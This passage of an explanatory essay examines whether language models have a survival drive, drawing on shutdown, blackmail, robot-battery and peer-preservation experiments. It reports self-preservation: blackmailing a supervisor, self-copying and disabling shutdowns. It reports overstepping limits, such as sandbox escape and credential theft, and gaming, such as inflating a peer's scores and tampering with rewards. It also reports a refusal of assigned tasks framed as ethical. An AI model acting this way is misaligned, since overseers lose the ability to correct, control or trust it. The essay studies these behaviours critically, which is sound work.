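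Masumori and Ikegami conclude that pretraining on human writing gives models survival habits. Their results are consistent with this, but all eight models had also gone through later stages of training, so the experiment can't show which stage produced the behavior.

The AI company Emergence has since run agents for weeks or months in virtual worlds with live news and weather. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* describes crime sprees and self-destruction. The project's researchers attribute the crimes to the long runs, which gave the agents time to develop distinct personalities. The self-destruction is hard to reconcile with a general survival drive.

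### A low battery and a broken charger

In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), the company Andon Labs had language models control a real wheeled robot built on an iRobot base. The robot's jobs included finding and delivering butter. Each model also had to look after the robot's battery, and could use ready-made commands to drive, check the battery and dock.

During early development, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was controlling the robot when the charging dock malfunctioned while the battery was running down. The model kept getting instructions to dock again. After more than 20 failed attempts, with the battery at 19 per cent, it was writing pages of mock error messages, notes from a robot's therapy session and songs for a musical about docking.

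This is weak evidence of a survival drive. The model's task was to dock, which could explain why it kept trying even if it had no drive to avoid running out of power. Its jokes drew on familiar films and musicals and did nothing to get the robot charged. Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce the episode in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failure, but its reaction was much milder.

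The episode led the researchers to design a stress test. They made a model believe that its battery was low and its charger was broken, then offered to fix the charger if it shared confidential information from an unattended laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, although it may not have understood that the contents were confidential. GPT-5 wouldn't send a picture but revealed where the laptop was. An experimenter would have to make the same requests when the battery was full to find out whether the low battery influenced either model.

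A model may also fail to protect a robot because it lacks information about the robot's body. One model tried to take a robot down some stairs. It began avoiding stairs after the researchers told it that the robot had wheels, but it sometimes misidentified stairs as a ramp. It once moved closer to some stairs to photograph them for a warning to people, and drove off the edge.

### Blackmail and the protection of other models

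Some tests have threatened a model with shutdown or replacement in a fictional company. In a simulation described in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down. The model had read in fictional emails that the supervisor planned to switch it off at 5 p.m. and was having an affair.

In a test by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, a chatbot copied itself to another server when it faced replacement. Hinton has cited this result as a sign that such systems don't want to be shut down. But Quanta Magazine points out that the researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and that "nothing else matters". They had also given it an email saying that the company was replacing it because the company no longer shared that goal.

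Google DeepMind research published in March 2026 suggests that prompts stressing the importance of a model's goal largely explain why models scheme to preserve themselves in shutdown tests. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the risk of such scheming dropped to almost nothing when this wording was removed. The DeepMind researchers added that businesses almost never use such wording.

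Models sometimes interfere with a shutdown even without that emphasis. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each had to assess another model's work or manage its files, and doing so faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. The prompts described past dealings between the two models but never asked one to protect the other. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts also didn't stress the importance of the task.

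All eight models sometimes protected a peer model, for example by inflating its scores, disabling its shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7 per cent of trials in which the two models had worked well together. The models also protected some peers they recognised as uncooperative, but less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted more openly than the others. It refused to do tasks that would shut down its peer, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal.

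The models also protected themselves more when another model was involved. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 1 per cent of trials when it was alone and in 31 per cent, on average, when it had a peer. A strong survival drive shouldn't depend so much on whether a peer is present. In some of their written reasoning, the models treated staying on as something they owed a partner. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, reasoned that if it were shut down, its peer would "lose its partner".

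Song's team doesn't know what causes the behaviour. Possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training text, a real motive to preserve AI systems, and safety training that has made the models' idea of harm too broad. An experimenter could test the last explanation by replacing the other AI with a human employee who would be fired after a poor review. If the models inflated the employee's scores just as often, a broad reluctance to cause harm would be a better explanation than loyalty to other AI systems. Song told Kahn that her team had not yet tried this.

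### Separating four explanations

The table lists four possible explanations for resistance to shutdown, each with an experiment that could help test it. More than one may be true, even of the same model.

| Explanation | Experiment | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Remove stories about people and machines fighting to survive from the pretraining text | Much less resistance, even if later training stays the same |
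| Reinforcement training on tasks | Test the same model before and after this training | More resistance afterwards |
| Instrumental reasoning within the prompt | Tell the model that another system will finish its task | Little or no resistance |
| Ambiguous instructions | Let the model ask the user whether the task or the shutdown matters more | Little or no resistance once the user answers |

Stuart Russell now emphasises imitation. In *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (Hindustan Times), he argues that developers have been building "imitation humans" since about 2020. He says that because people want to stay alive, a system trained on their writing is likely to acquire the same aim. The robot in his earlier coffee example protected itself only so that it could deliver the coffee.

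Russell cites the blackmail tests as evidence that AI systems have a very strong self-preservation instinct. But models can also resort to coercion when their survival isn't at stake. Anthropic (2026) describes a real case in which a volunteer rejected code that an AI agent had submitted to a software project. The agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, provide better evidence for imitation. They suspected that Anthropic's models had resorted to blackmail because a model treats the test as the start of a dramatic story and acts as it predicts an AI character would. To check, they trained a model on new fictional stories about AI systems that acted well. The model then misbehaved less in the tests, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. A larger collection of such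 stories, combined with documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in one sabotage test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. This too suggests that the character a model plays affects its behavior. The models may therefore be imitating science fiction machines more than people who want to stay alive. Removing each kind of text from the training data separately would show which matters more.

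Reinforcement training could produce resistance to shutdown in another way. Suppose a model is learning to write software, and a faulty script sometimes interrupts its work. The model gets a reward of 1 if it gets around the script and finishes, and 0 if it stops. Training will strengthen the habit of getting around obstacles, and the model may then get around a shutdown script too.

A model with a habit of finishing tasks would have learned self-preserving behaviour from reward, but not necessarily a survival drive. An experimenter could tell the two apart by replacing the shutdown script in Palisade's test with one that cancels the remaining problems but leaves the model running. If the model interfered with both scripts equally often, that would suggest a habit of finishing tasks.

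Kutasov and colleagues came closest to comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning. They considered whether rewards were unintentionally encouraging blackmail, but their models' behaviour in the tests improved during reinforcement learning, even in a model that hadn't been trained on the new material. They concluded that the main problem was a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. When a model had to act as an agent and use tools, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining.

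This is evidence against reward as the main source of the blackmail. But many of the measurements averaged blackmail with sabotage and framing someone for a crime, so they don't measure self-protection alone. The training also rewarded harmless behaviour, which could have hidden a smaller effect of rewards for completing tasks.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model, Hacker-Opus, on many tasks that it could cheat at. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in simulated tests the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. None of these actions shows that it would protect itself when there was no reward to gain. Running Palisade's test on the model before and after this training would directly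 test whether the rewards had increased its resistance to shutdown.

Reinforcement learning might also encourage self-protection indirectly. OpenAI notes that versions of several leading models have reasoned during training about what their grader will reward. A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or because approval could help it protect some other goal, for example by keeping the model from being changed. Evidence that a model reasons about its grader doesn't alone show which motive it has.

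If models resist shutdown because of instrumental reasoning within the prompt, their resistance should depend on whether they have a goal that a shutdown would interrupt. *SchemeArena* (2026) tested goals and pressure separately in four models. With an explicit long-term goal, their rates of scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal, rose sharply to between 74 and 81 per cent. Scheming covers more than resistance to shutdown, but the result supports the view that a goal in the prompt can trigger such behaviour. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* describes simple tests in which models always complied with a shutdown when the prompt contained no conflicting goal.

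The peer-protection results fit this explanation less well, because protecting the other model interfered with the assigned task. The explanation could still hold if the scenario suggested a further goal, such as loyalty to a partner, but the model would then be inferring a goal that the user never gave it.

Instrumental reasoning, in which a model resists shutdown to finish its task, is hard to distinguish from confusion over ambiguous instructions, because a clear instruction to allow shutdown can remove the resistance in either case. The instruction resolves any doubt about what the user wants, but it also takes priority over the task the model was trying to finish. An experimenter could instead ask the model beforehand what the user would want if a shutdown interrupted the task. If the model correctly predicts that the user would want the shutdown, then resists it anyway, it isn't confused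 about the user's wishes.

Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 67 per cent of runs even after the instructions covered unfinished tasks, so its behaviour is hard to attribute to ambiguous instructions alone. According to Live Science, Palisade also thought that neither ambiguity nor survival behaviour could be the whole explanation.

A model with a survival drive should show at least some resistance to shutdown even when it has finished its task and the instructions are clear. It should also resist other threats, such as deletion, replacement or loss of computing power. The DeepMind test that threatened to wipe the models covered some of these conditions and found no resistance, but it included only three models from 2025.

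### The sceptical case

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the instrumental argument assumes an unrealistic kind of intelligence. A person who agrees to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't try to gather all the world's resources or make sure nobody can interfere. She thinks people see a survival instinct in chatbots because chatbots use language so well. Nobody worries that Sora, a video generator, will try to avoid being switched off before it finishes a video.

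The comparison also leaves out that the models in the shutdown tests, unlike Sora, could run commands and change files. Fluent language may lead people to misjudge a model's motives, but it can't explain why a shutdown script failed to run.

Ezequiel Di Paolo objects, as Marshall does, that a language model's activity doesn't sustain it, so it has nothing of its own at stake. He describes a robot that might really care. Its skills would weaken if it didn't use them, but using them could make it overheat, so it would have to keep balancing the two risks. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. In Di Paolo's view, self-preservation has to be such a system's most basic concern and can't be a subgoal of another task.

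If he is right, none of the shutdown tests could show a survival drive in his sense, but a model with nothing at stake could still resist shutdown.

Quanta Magazine's article goes further and concludes that there is no reason to fear AI systems tricking people to avoid shutdown unless people tell them to. The peer-protection study counts against this, since its prompts never told the models to prevent a shutdown. But the models may only have been playing a part the scenario suggested. Mitchell accepts that a system that was only role-playing could still do catastrophic damage if it had access to the real world and someone's bank account.
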